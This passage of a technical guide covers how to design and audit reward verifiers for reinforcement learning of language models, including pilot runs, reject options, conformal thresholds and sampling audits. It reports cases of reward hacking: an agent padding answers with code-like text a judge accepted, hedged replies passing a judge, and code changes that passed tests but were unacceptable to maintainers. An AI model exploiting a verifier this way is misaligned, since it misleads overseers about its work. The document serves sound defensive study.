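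The size of the effect did not replicate. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times in a different software framework, varying the model, its preparation and other settings. The true reward was lower than with exact training every time, by more than two standard errors in seven cases. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original runs. They tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none explained the difference. Lenient verifiers still did more harm per unit of selection error, but the ratio was too uncertain to confirm the original size. On 14 real access policies, the audit gave similar readings, but the task was too easy for training to test those readings.

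Selection error and leniency are therefore useful for comparing candidate gates and deciding which to reject, but not for predicting how much damage a gate will do. The evidence also comes from small models and one narrow task.

### The pilot run

A pilot trains the policy against the gate for a limited number of steps while the trusted check scores its outputs without affecting the reward, as in the training runs by Huang and colleagues. Wan and colleagues propose summarizing the result as

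transfer ratio = rise in trusted score / rise in gate's score

between the first and last checkpoints. A ratio of 1 means that the trusted check confirms the whole gain, and a negative ratio means that the policy got worse while its reward rose. The ratio is unstable when the gate's score has hardly changed, so the developer should report both rises as well. Gupta and Joshi recommend also measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

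*Gaia2* reports that, at this stage, an agent rewarded by an early version of the paper's verifier learned to fill its final message with increasingly complex code-like text. The text contained no useful answer, but the judge model inside the verifier accepted it. The developers then added a check on the message's style, which prevented this in later runs.

The pilot should use the real policy and settings, since Deng and colleagues found that the settings affect when a policy starts exploiting a loophole. A weaker stand-in for the policy can also hide the problem. In one replication by Arunkumar and colleagues, a model showed almost no damage from the sufficiency verifier until the researchers gave it more preparatory training.

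A pilot that shows no exploitation is limited evidence because it is short. In the experiments described earlier, exploitation often began only after 200 steps or more, so a 100-step pilot would have missed it. Even a full-length pilot can miss the problem by chance. If half of all runs against a gate would collapse, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, one full-length pilot has a 50% chance of revealing the problem and three have an 88% chance.

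*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends logging each output's answer, answer key, reward and any tool calls, along with the version of the reward code so that old entries can still be interpreted after the code changes. The developer can then track quantities that the reward should not affect, such as length or the frequency of particular keywords. Tracking the share of groups in which every output earned the same reward takes almost no extra work, and would have exposed the outcome-only verifier within a few steps.

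*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two large models, describes a similar process at scale. Before training, agents searched the environments for exploits over several rounds of cleanup. Audits continued during training, because a changing policy may find shortcuts that the screening missed. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of the recorded attempts, although this figure includes only the exploits that the checks caught.

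### Deciding whether to start: a worked example

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 8,000 physics questions, using a judge model that compares each final answer with an answer key. The planned run will sample a million outputs. The starting policy is right 30% of the time, and physicists provide the trusted check. The tests produce these findings:

| Finding | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
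| The gate rejects 8% of correct answers, mostly because of unusual units | Tolerate | This mainly slows learning |
| Of 400 passes from the starting policy, 12 are wrong, each in a different way | Tolerate | The policy has no single behaviour to repeat |
| A gradient search finds a nonsense string that passes, with a probability of 1 in 10^30 under the policy | Tolerate | The run will almost certainly never sample it |
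| On 150 questions, every pass is false | Repair | Training can reward only wrong answers there, so the developer should correct or remove the questions |
| By the end of the pilot, all outputs pass in 35% of groups | Repair | These groups teach nothing, so harder questions should replace them |
| The gate passes 60% of replies that hedge between two answers, and the starting policy wrote 8 such replies in 16,000 outputs | Stop | The behaviour works on many questions, and the policy already produces it |
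| In the pilot, the gate's score rises by 0.12 and the trusted score by 0.03 | Stop | The trusted check confirms only a quarter of the gain |

This gate is good by the usual measures. Its false-pass rate on the starting policy is about 1.2%, and its J is about 0.91. The hedged replies account for a tiny part of that false-pass rate, but at their starting frequency the full run would produce about 500 of them and reward about 300.

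Either of the last two findings is enough reason to delay the run. After changing the judge to reject hedged replies, the developer has to repeat the search and the pilot, because the policy will be trained against a different gate. Even if the starting policy had written no hedged replies in 16,000 outputs, the developer should still fix the fault before training, because the true rate could be nearly 190 in a million.

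## Designing a gate that rejects what it cannot judge

In the physics example, the judge passed 60% of replies that hedged between two answers. It could only pass or fail each reply, whether or not its instructions covered hedging. A gate with a third verdict, unsure, can hold back outputs it cannot judge reliably. Such a gate is fail-closed if an output earns reward only when there is positive evidence that it is good. Timeouts, crashes, answers the parser cannot read, and outputs unlike anything in the checker's training data then count as unsure.

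### Chow's rule

How much doubt justifies holding an output back depends on three costs. Say that a false pass costs A, a false block costs B, and holding an output back costs C. For an output that is good with probability p, the expected cost of each verdict is

- pass: (1 − p) · A
- fail: p · B
- unsure: C

Passing has a lower expected loss than holding back when p is above 1 − C/A, and failing does when p is below C/B. Between the two thresholds, it is best to hold back with a verdict of "unsure". This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If C is more than AB/(A + B), the thresholds cross and holding back is never the best choice.

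When both errors have a penalty of 1, the thresholds are C and 1 − C. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule requires knowing only which side of each threshold p falls on, not its exact value. In training, a false pass usually does more harm than a false block. With A = 10, B = 1 and C = 0.5, the gate passes outputs with p above 0.95 and fails those with p below 0.5.

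The rule is optimal only if the gate's estimates of p are accurate, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that other thresholds do better when the estimates are inaccurate. A judge's stated confidence is rarely an accurate probability, so a developer can instead treat the judge's output as a plain score and choose the two thresholds that minimize total cost on labelled outputs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes this approach as picking two points on the ROC curve.

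### Ten thousand outputs and two thresholds

Suppose a gate estimates p for 10,000 outputs, of which 3,000 are good:

| Estimated p | Good outputs | Bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 1,800 | 20 |
| 0.91 to 0.95 | 280 | 20 |
| 0.5 to 0.91 | 620 | 460 |
| Below 0.5 | 300 | 6,500 |

With the costs above, the best single threshold is about 0.91, where a false pass and a false block have the same expected cost. The next table compares it with a threshold of 0.5 and with Chow's two thresholds:

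| Rule | False passes | False blocks | Held back | Bad share among passes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass above 0.5 | 500 | 300 | 0 | 15.6% | 5,300 |
| Pass above 0.91 | 40 | 920 | 0 | 1.9% | 1,320 |
| Pass above 0.95, fail below 0.5 | 20 | 300 | 1,380 | 1.1% | 1,190 |

Most of the improvement comes from the stricter threshold for passing. The third verdict adds a smaller gain, and only if the developer does something useful with the 1,380 outputs held back, 900 of which are good. If those outputs earn no reward, the algorithm treats them like failures, and the lower threshold makes no difference.

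### Risk and coverage

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines selective classification as classification with an option to abstain. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides, and selective risk is its average error on those cases. In the example, Chow's thresholds give a coverage of 86% and a selective risk of 3.7%. A risk-coverage curve shows how the two change as the thresholds move.

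The usual aim, as in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), is the highest coverage that keeps risk below a target. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) did this for neural networks, using labelled data to find a threshold that keeps risk below the target with a chosen probability. On the ImageNet image benchmark, they guaranteed an error of at most 2% with 99.9% probability, while the network answered for just under 60% of images. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses.

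A more useful plot for a training gate shows the share of passing outputs that are bad against the share of good outputs that pass. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.91 cuts the bad share from 15.6% to 1.9%, while the share of good outputs that pass falls from 90% to 69%. Raising it again to 0.95 rejects another 280 good outputs to remove 20 bad ones. Whether even stricter thresholds would help depends on the slope of the ROC curve at its corner, as explained earlier.

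### Margin and distance

The simplest measure of doubt is the margin, which is how far the checker's score lies from the point where the verdict would change. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) compute a yes-or-no judge's score by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" at the first word of the reply. Some rules also have a margin. Wan and colleagues give the example of a robot gripper that must close within 0.25 metres of a table. Closing at 0.1 metres satisfies the rule easily, but at 0.24 metres a small sensor error could reverse the verdict. A test suite has no such margin, because a program either passes every test or doesn't.

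*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily an error in a learned reward model could reverse an update. The method divides the size of an output's advantage by the distance between the output's features and the average features of its group. The result is the smallest change in the reward model's final layer that would make training suppress an output it would otherwise reinforce, or the reverse. Outputs for which this change is small get less weight in the update, without a hard cut-off. In most of the settings tested, the resulting policies won more comparisons judged by a gold reward model than policies from competing methods did.

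A checker's margin can also be large on inputs far from its training data. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves this for a common type of network. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and is a linear function within each one. A straight line away from the data eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the scores of two classes normally grows without limit and confidence approaches 100%. The proof does not carry over directly to language models, which rescale their internal values at every layer. But the judges that approved empty replies similarly gave a clear verdict on a kind of input they were unprepared for.

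A gate therefore also needs a measure of how unfamiliar an output is. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built one into a model that compares two responses:

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is the list of features that the model computes for the pair, and λ is a scaling factor. The matrix Σ is small in directions that the training examples covered well and large in directions they did not, so u is close to 1 for familiar pairs and higher for unfamiliar ones. Dividing the raw score by u moves the model's confidence towards 50%. A raw score of 3 normally means 95% confidence, but at u = 1.5 it becomes 2, or 88%. Because u reflects only differences that the features capture, a wrong solution written in a familiar style may still get a u close to 1.

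### Conformal p-values

Margins and distances have no natural scale, so the right threshold is not obvious. A conformal p-value converts any score into a rate. The developer takes n outputs that a trusted check has labelled bad and records the gate's score for each. For a new output with score s,

p-value = (1 + number of the bad outputs that score at least s) / (n + 1)

The gate passes the output only if its p-value is at most α. If the output is bad and comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so its chance of passing is at most α. The expected false-pass rate is therefore at most α however poor the checker is, though a poor checker passes few good outputs.

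For example, suppose 4 of 999 bad outputs score at least as high as the new output. The p-value is 0.005, so the new output passes at α = 1%. With only 50 labelled bad outputs, the lowest possible p-value is about 2%, so no output can pass at α = 1%. The gate therefore rejects outputs when it has too little evidence, as a fail-closed gate should.

The guarantee limits the false-pass rate, not the bad share among passes, which still depends on how often the policy is right.

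The same method uses distance to test for unfamiliar outputs. The developer compares a new output's distance with the distances of a sample of ordinary outputs, and holds the new output back if almost none of the sample are as far away. At α = 1%, the gate would hold back at most about 1% of ordinary outputs for this reason.

### Why training breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled outputs and the new one have the same joint probability in any order. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) informally describes this as requiring that the data's distribution not change over time. Independent outputs from one fixed policy meet this condition.

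Training changes the policy in response to the gate's verdicts. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls this feedback covariate shift. Suppose the gate accepts only one kind of bad output, which makes up 1% of the starting policy's bad outputs. If training raises that share to 40%, the false-pass rate also rises to 40%, but each of those outputs still gets a p-value of 1% or less.

One response is to recalibrate on fresh outputs. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) does this at intervals, although it uses conformal thresholds to decide how many outputs to sample per prompt, not which ones to reward. Its coverage guarantee is for a fixed policy, so it no longer strictly applies after the next update. An answer key also made new calibration labels easy to get. A gate would need trusted labels for new bad outputs at each recalibration.

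Another response is to weight each calibration output by how much more or less likely it has become. *Conformal Policy Control* notes that such weights are hard to evaluate for high-dimensional data, which has limited the use of these methods in practice. Weighting also cannot account for behaviour that is missing from the calibration set.

### Confident errors

None of these measures catches a bad output that the gate passes with high confidence. In the worked example, 20 bad outputs scored above 0.95. Suppose 15 of them take the same form, and training raises that form from 15 outputs in 10,000 to 1,500 while everything else becomes proportionally rarer. The bad share among passes then rises from 1.1% to about 50%. The number of outputs held back falls from 1,380 to about 1,175, so the gate seems to be working better.

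Using several checkers, and holding back any output on which they disagree, would help if they made different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. To measure how much independent information the judges provided, Kohli used

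effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, so a gate that accepted only unanimous verdicts would hold back 68% of the items and still be wrong on 9% of the rest. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. However, a separate test in which the judges chose the better of two responses gave a similar figure of 2.0 effective votes.

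Choosing more varied judges has limited benefit. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. One cause, found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. A judge is therefore likely to miss the mistakes it shares with the policy.

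A second judge used only for difficult cases has the same weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and sending cases from one kind of judge to the other gained little. Agreement is stronger evidence when the checkers rely on different information, as when one judge reads a program and a test runs it.

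### What to do with an unsure output

During training, the developer can give an unsure output no reward, drop it from the update or send it to a costlier check. Suppose a group of 16 has 4 passes, 4 unsure outputs and 8 failures, and a costlier check would find that 3 of the unsure outputs are good. The advantages under GRPO are:

| Treatment | Each pass | Each unsure output | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
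| No reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Drop from the update | +1.41 | None | −0.71 |
| Costlier check | +1.13 | +1.13 if good, −0.88 if bad | −0.88 |

Giving no reward to outputs that the gate cannot judge trains the policy to avoid them, including new approaches that are correct. Dropping these outputs from the update removes that pressure, but they may become more common as failures become less likely. Gupta and Joshi give the example of responses cut off at a length limit, which a checker often cannot judge fairly. Penalizing these responses adds noise to the reward. Leaving them out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

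Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, compared several treatments in mathematics training without an answer key. For each problem, the policy's most common answer among eight attempts went to Lean, a language for checking proofs. If Lean verified the answer, every output that gave it earned a reward. Otherwise the result was inconclusive, since the answer might be wrong or the system might have failed to find a proof. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks:

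| Reward when the check was inconclusive | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| For the most common answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| For a randomly chosen answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Training with true answers, for comparison | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Here, giving no reward is the same as dropping the group, because the verdict applies to all eight outputs and leaves no reward differences to learn from. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) likewise skips the update if no candidate answer passes its check. ResZero, the method that Chen and colleagues recommend, slightly penalizes the most common answer and favours the less common answers with the most support among the remaining outputs. It is not fail-closed, because it can reinforce unverified answers.

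ResZero beats no reward by 0.7 to 1.9 points, which may be within the noise. By the paper's formulas, rewarding the most common answer after an inconclusive check is the same as plain majority voting, since that answer earns the reward either way. Yet a separate majority-voting baseline scored 32.6, 30.9 and 41.4, up to seven points higher than rewarding the most common answer after an inconclusive check. Chance or implementation details can therefore affect scores more than the choice between ResZero and no reward. The evidence against rewarding the most common answer or a random one is stronger, since each scored well below no reward on two of the three models.

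A second check that uses more compute can recover good outputs the first checker was unsure about, and it works best on the cases where the first checker is least certain. Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to judge the pairs of responses least familiar to a small reward model. On a benchmark designed to mislead reward models with style, the small model was right 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 was right 88.1% of the time. Sending the least familiar 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number were chosen at random. The difference was smaller in training. With about 18% of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1, the policy won 29.8% of its comparisons on a chat benchmark, compared with 28.5% with random selection and 28.1% with no second judge.

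Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. They also cite TinyV, which uses a small model to review only the outputs that a rule-based checker has rejected. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each step take 6% longer. However, a second check on rejected outputs can only add passes, and the TinyV study did not report how many of the added passes were false.

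### What a strict gate teaches the policy to avoid

A stricter threshold reduces false passes, but it can make the policy abandon a whole kind of correct answer. Yue and Vance measured this in 814 training runs. The policies, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters in the main experiments, answered short factual questions or said they did not know. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for saying they did not know.

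At its default threshold, a judge with 9 billion parameters accepted so many wrong answers that the policies never learned to abstain. The researchers then raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. A Llama model trained against this stricter judge refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that it had known before training. None of these questions had appeared in training. When the researchers prevented the model from saying it didn't know, it got 94% of the refused capitals right.

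A handful of verdicts caused this. The 750 training questions included 12 about former states that the model answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. It gave one of them a probability of 0.96, just below the threshold of about 0.98. A milder threshold, at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, led to a third as many wrong answers as the default threshold. Llama's overall score hardly changed, but it still refused 42% of questions about former-state capitals. When the researchers kept this milder gate but set the 12 verdicts by hand, Llama refused 5% of these questions if they accepted all 12 answers and 90% if they rejected all 12.

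A majority vote of five judges caused similar losses, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers. In earlier experiments, policies could get around false blocks by changing the form of their answers, such as by answering in another language. That was not possible here, because rewording an answer does not change which capital it names. The evidence comes from short factual questions, and both lost categories were in the same dataset, so the effect may be weaker in open-ended tasks.

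Yue and Vance also tried an abstaining reward that needed no judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and used the most common one as the answer key if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, only an admission of ignorance earned reward. On average, this worked about as well as the real answer key, and the policies refused only 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals. The exception was an overconfident policy whose answers were right only half the time even when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. It scored 3.4 points lower than with the real answer key until they required 27 samples to agree.

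Accuracy and the overall abstention rate did not reveal the lost categories. Yue and Vance therefore recommend counting the judge's rejections by kind of question before training, using answers that the untrained policy gives consistently or a sample known to be correct. During training, the developer also needs trusted verdicts on some outputs that the gate holds back. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), whose method updates its threshold as new verdicts arrive, explains that checking only accepted cases can never justify relaxing the threshold. Checking a random tenth of all cases keeps the method's guarantee valid, but finding a better threshold can take up to ten times as long.

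## Estimating how many passing outputs are bad

Once training starts, the developer needs to know what share of the rewarded outputs are bad. The formula for this share, q, requires the gate's false-pass rate and the policy's accuracy, and training changes both. The training log does not record q either, so the developer has to label a sample of the passing outputs with a trusted check.

### Why the training log cannot answer

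Moya and colleagues prove that the log looks the same whether or not some accepted outputs are wrong. They compare two imaginary runs with the same starting policy, prompts, gate and random numbers, which differ only in that some of the outputs the gate accepts are wrong in the second run. At the first step, both policies get the same prompt and write the same output, the gate returns the same verdict, and the algorithm makes the same update. The policies are therefore still identical at the second step, and at every step after it. The two logs are identical too, as is anything calculated from them, such as pass rates or gradients. An alarm that uses only the log goes off in both runs or in neither, so its chance of catching an exploited run equals its chance of a false alarm on a clean one.

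Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong does not help identify which ones. The log would be the same if every good accepted output were bad and every bad one were good. A guess about a particular output that is right under one labelling is wrong under the other, so any way of guessing is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them.

The proof requires a fixed gate and a log with no information about correctness beyond the gate's verdicts. The assumption that the gate never rejects a good output matters less. Without it, there are more possible labellings, but they still include the ones that produce identical logs.

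The result rules out a guarantee, but a monitor can still succeed. It applies when, as far as the developer knows, any accepted output could be right or wrong. A developer who knows that a bare heading cannot answer a physics question can rule out many labellings, and can find the headings that passed by reading the log. Even one trusted label on an accepted output also rules out some labellings.

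### A random audit

The basic audit has three steps. The developer draws passing outputs at random from a recent checkpoint, has a trusted check label each one as good or bad, and reports the bad share with an interval. Suppose physicists label 400 passes and find 12 bad ones. The estimate is 12/400, or 3.0%. A good choice for the interval is Wilson's formula, where p̂ is the observed share, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

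(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the checkpoint's policy produced 100,000 rewarded outputs, between 1,700 and 5,200 of them were probably bad. The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 1.3% to 4.7%. It works poorly for rare errors, and when the audit finds no bad outputs, both ends of the interval are 0%.

Some passing outputs may be bad even if an audit finds none. If a fraction q of passing outputs is bad, the chance of seeing no bad outputs in n random draws is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. Finding none in 400 draws therefore gives a 95% confidence upper bound on q of about 0.75%, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 labels.

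Depending on how the developer samples and weights the passes, an audit can estimate either the share of passes that are bad or the share of reinforcement that goes to bad passes. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a pass rate of 90% and 1% of their passes bad, and the other half are hard, with a pass rate of 10% and 20% of their passes bad. A random sample of all passes comes mostly from the easy prompts, and on average 2.9% of it is bad. But GRPO gives each pass on a hard prompt a larger advantage. In large groups, the easy and hard prompts receive the same total positive advantage, so bad outputs receive 10.5% of the reinforcement. The developer can estimate this second figure from the same audit by weighting each labelled pass by its advantage.

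An audit report should state the checkpoint, the sampling method, the number of labels and the interval. Wan and colleagues complain that agreement rates for robot verifiers usually appear without an interval, and that the error rate of the human reference rarely appears.

### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

Auditors make mistakes too. An auditor's sensitivity, Se, is the share of bad passes that the auditor marks as bad, and the specificity, Sp, is the share of good passes that the auditor clears. If the auditor marks a share p̂ of the sample as bad, a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 gives

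q̂ = (p̂ + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With p̂ = 3.0%, Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.99, the corrected share is 0.02/0.79, or about 2.5%. That is about 10 bad outputs in the sample of 400. The auditor caught about 8 of them and wrongly marked about 4 of the 390 good outputs as bad.

When most passes are good, the estimate depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected bad share, with 3.0% marked bad and a sensitivity of 0.80 |
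|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.5% |
| 0.98 | 1.3% |
| 0.97 | 0% |
| 0.95 | Below zero |

Developers rarely know specificity this precisely. If the auditor clears 99 of 100 outputs known to be good, the 95% interval for specificity runs from 94.6% to 99.8%, and the corrected bad share could be anywhere from zero to 3.5%. If the auditor clears 990 of 1,000, the range for the bad share narrows to between 1.5% and 3.1%. Neither range for the bad share accounts for sampling error in the 400 audited passes.

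Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine all the sources of error. In the notation used here, the standard error is

√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − q)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + q²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ) / (Se + Sp − 1)

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of known good and known bad outputs used to measure the auditor. With n = 400, m₀ = 100 and m₁ = 50, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate of 2.5% is barely distinguishable from zero. More than half of the variance comes from the uncertainty about specificity, and about 1% comes from the uncertainty about sensitivity. The best split of calibration labels in this example is roughly ten known good outputs for each known bad one. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find the right split. It is also cheap to have a second expert recheck the 12 outputs marked bad, which raises specificity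 at the risk of clearing a few outputs that really are bad.

Model auditors' specificity is often too low for this job. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews made a similar point. On labelled pairs, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. A specificity of 91/94 is good enough for measuring something common, but an auditor with that specificity would mark about 3.2% of passes as bad even if all of them were good. In Zhang's comparison of leaky and hardened tests, where the auditor was the larger test suite, only about half of the apparent false passes were wrong code.

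The correction also assumes that the auditor's error rates are the same on the calibration outputs and the audited ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when they differ. Two judges graded answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For one judge, Youden's index (Se + Sp − 1) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the corrected estimate, which used the same error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The uncorrected estimate put it 12.7 points behind. Any mismatch in the error rates carries over to the corrected estimate, divided by Youden's index.

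Two checkpoints of one policy can differ in the same way. If the auditor's specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.98 while the true bad share stays at 2.5%, correcting with the old value makes the bad share appear to rise to 3.8%. The developer therefore needs new calibration labels as training proceeds.

### Code changes that passed their tests

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did an audit of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for 95 reported issues. All the changes in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

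METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection was weak evidence that a change was bad. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which in its example turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a specificity of 0.68 and an assumed sensitivity of 1, meaning that maintainers never accept a bad change.

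After the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the share of issues solved was 24.2 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The true uncertainty is larger than that standard error, because METR treated the 68% as exact. With only 47 human-written changes, the 95% interval for that rate is about 54% to 80%, so a raw rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted rate anywhere from 43% to 63%. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted one in ten, the adjusted rate would fall from 50% to 41%.

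The estimate also depends on what counts as bad. Maintainers rejected some changes for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, and others for poor style or for not following the project's standards. A developer who cares only about whether the code works would count fewer changes as bad. Rajan's reviewing model, which looked only for wrong fixes, marked far fewer passing changes as bad. METR's audit was also stricter than ordinary practice because the models couldn't revise their work after feedback.

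METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid changes, using a small sample of changes that had failed them. It found a wrongly rejected change for only 1 of 27 issues. The tests were therefore much more likely to pass unacceptable work than to block acceptable work, at least for these models, the newest of which is from 2025.

### Getting more from each label

In a random sample, most labels go to outputs that are obviously fine. If some outputs look more suspicious than others, the developer can use that to get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels.

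Stratified sampling divides the passes into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. If stratum h holds a share W_h of the passes and n_h labels show a bad share of q̂_h, then

q̂ = Σ W_h·q̂_h, with a standard error of √( Σ W_h²·q̂_h(1 − q̂_h)/n_h )

The standard error is smallest when n_h is proportional to W_h√(q_h(1 − q_h)), a rule called Neyman allocation. The developer does not know q_h in advance, but a rough guess from a pilot is enough. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes recent work that uses approximate versions of this rule to choose which examples to evaluate.

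Suppose a cheap monitor flags 500 of 10,000 passes. Of the flagged passes, 200 are bad, and so are 100 of the other 9,500, for an overall bad share of 3%. The table compares ways of spending 400 labels:

| Flagged passes labelled | Unflagged passes labelled | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 (random sample) | About 380 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 320 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.71 |
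| 360 | 40 | 1.5 |

Moderately oversampling flagged outputs helps, but extreme oversampling is worse than random sampling. With only 40 labels on unflagged outputs, the audit has a 65% chance of finding no bad ones among them. The estimated bad share would then be about 2%, and it would exclude the false passes that the monitor failed to flag, which the developer knows least about.

If the monitor gives a score instead of a flag, the developer can give each output i its own chance π_i of entering the audit. Each bad output found then counts 1/π_i times:

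q̂ = (1/N) · Σ b_i/π_i

where N is the total number of passes, the sum runs over the audited outputs, and b_i is 1 if output i is bad and 0 otherwise. In the second row of the table, a bad flagged output counts about 6 times and a bad unflagged one about 30 times. Without these weights, the audit would report a bad share of almost 9%.

Moya and colleagues use the same weighting to estimate how training should respond to audited errors. They note that every accepted output must have a known, positive chance of being audited, and that very small chances make the estimate noisy. One remedy is to mix in ordinary random draws, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does to measure very low failure rates. If half the audit is a random sample, no output can count more than twice as much as it would in a fully random audit.

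When errors are very rare, sampling them more often and then reweighting can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used this method to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to particular requests. With only 1,000 samples, it got close to the results of 10,000 ordinary samples.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

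A model can label every pass, but measuring its error rates requires human labels, and people could use that time to label passes directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the model is worth using with the Rogan–Gladen correction. By their formula, if 2.5% of passes are bad, an estimate using a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 has about 11% less variance than one using human labels alone. If the model's specificity is 0.98, the estimate has about 54% more variance. On a benchmark of chatbot comparisons, none of the seven judges they tested would have beaten human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did well enough to beat them on an easier benchmark.

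*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that uses both kinds of label without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The model labels all the passes, people label a random sample of them, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the model's average. In a version with an adjustable weight λ,

q̂ = λ · (model's bad share over all passes) + average of (human label − λ · model label) over the sample

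where a label is 1 for bad and 0 for good. If λ is 0, this is the ordinary human audit. If λ is 1, it is the original method. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model's labels are biased, and with a well-chosen λ its variance is no higher than that of human labels alone.

The monitor from the table can serve as the model. It flags 5.0% of all 10,000 passes. In a random sample of 400, people find 12 bad outputs, or 3.0%, and the monitor flags 22, or 5.5%. Because the monitor flags a larger share of the sample than of all passes, 3.0% is probably a slight overestimate. With λ = 0.39, the adjusted estimate is 3.0% + 0.39 × (5.0% − 5.5%), or 2.8%.

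The choice of λ matters because this monitor is mediocre. Setting λ to 0.39 lowers the standard error from 0.85 points to about 0.74, but setting it to 1 raises the error to about 1.0, so the machine labels make the estimate less precise. A monitor that caught 90% of bad passes and flagged only 0.3% of good ones would lower the standard error to about 0.4, which would take about 1,800 human labels to achieve without machine labels.

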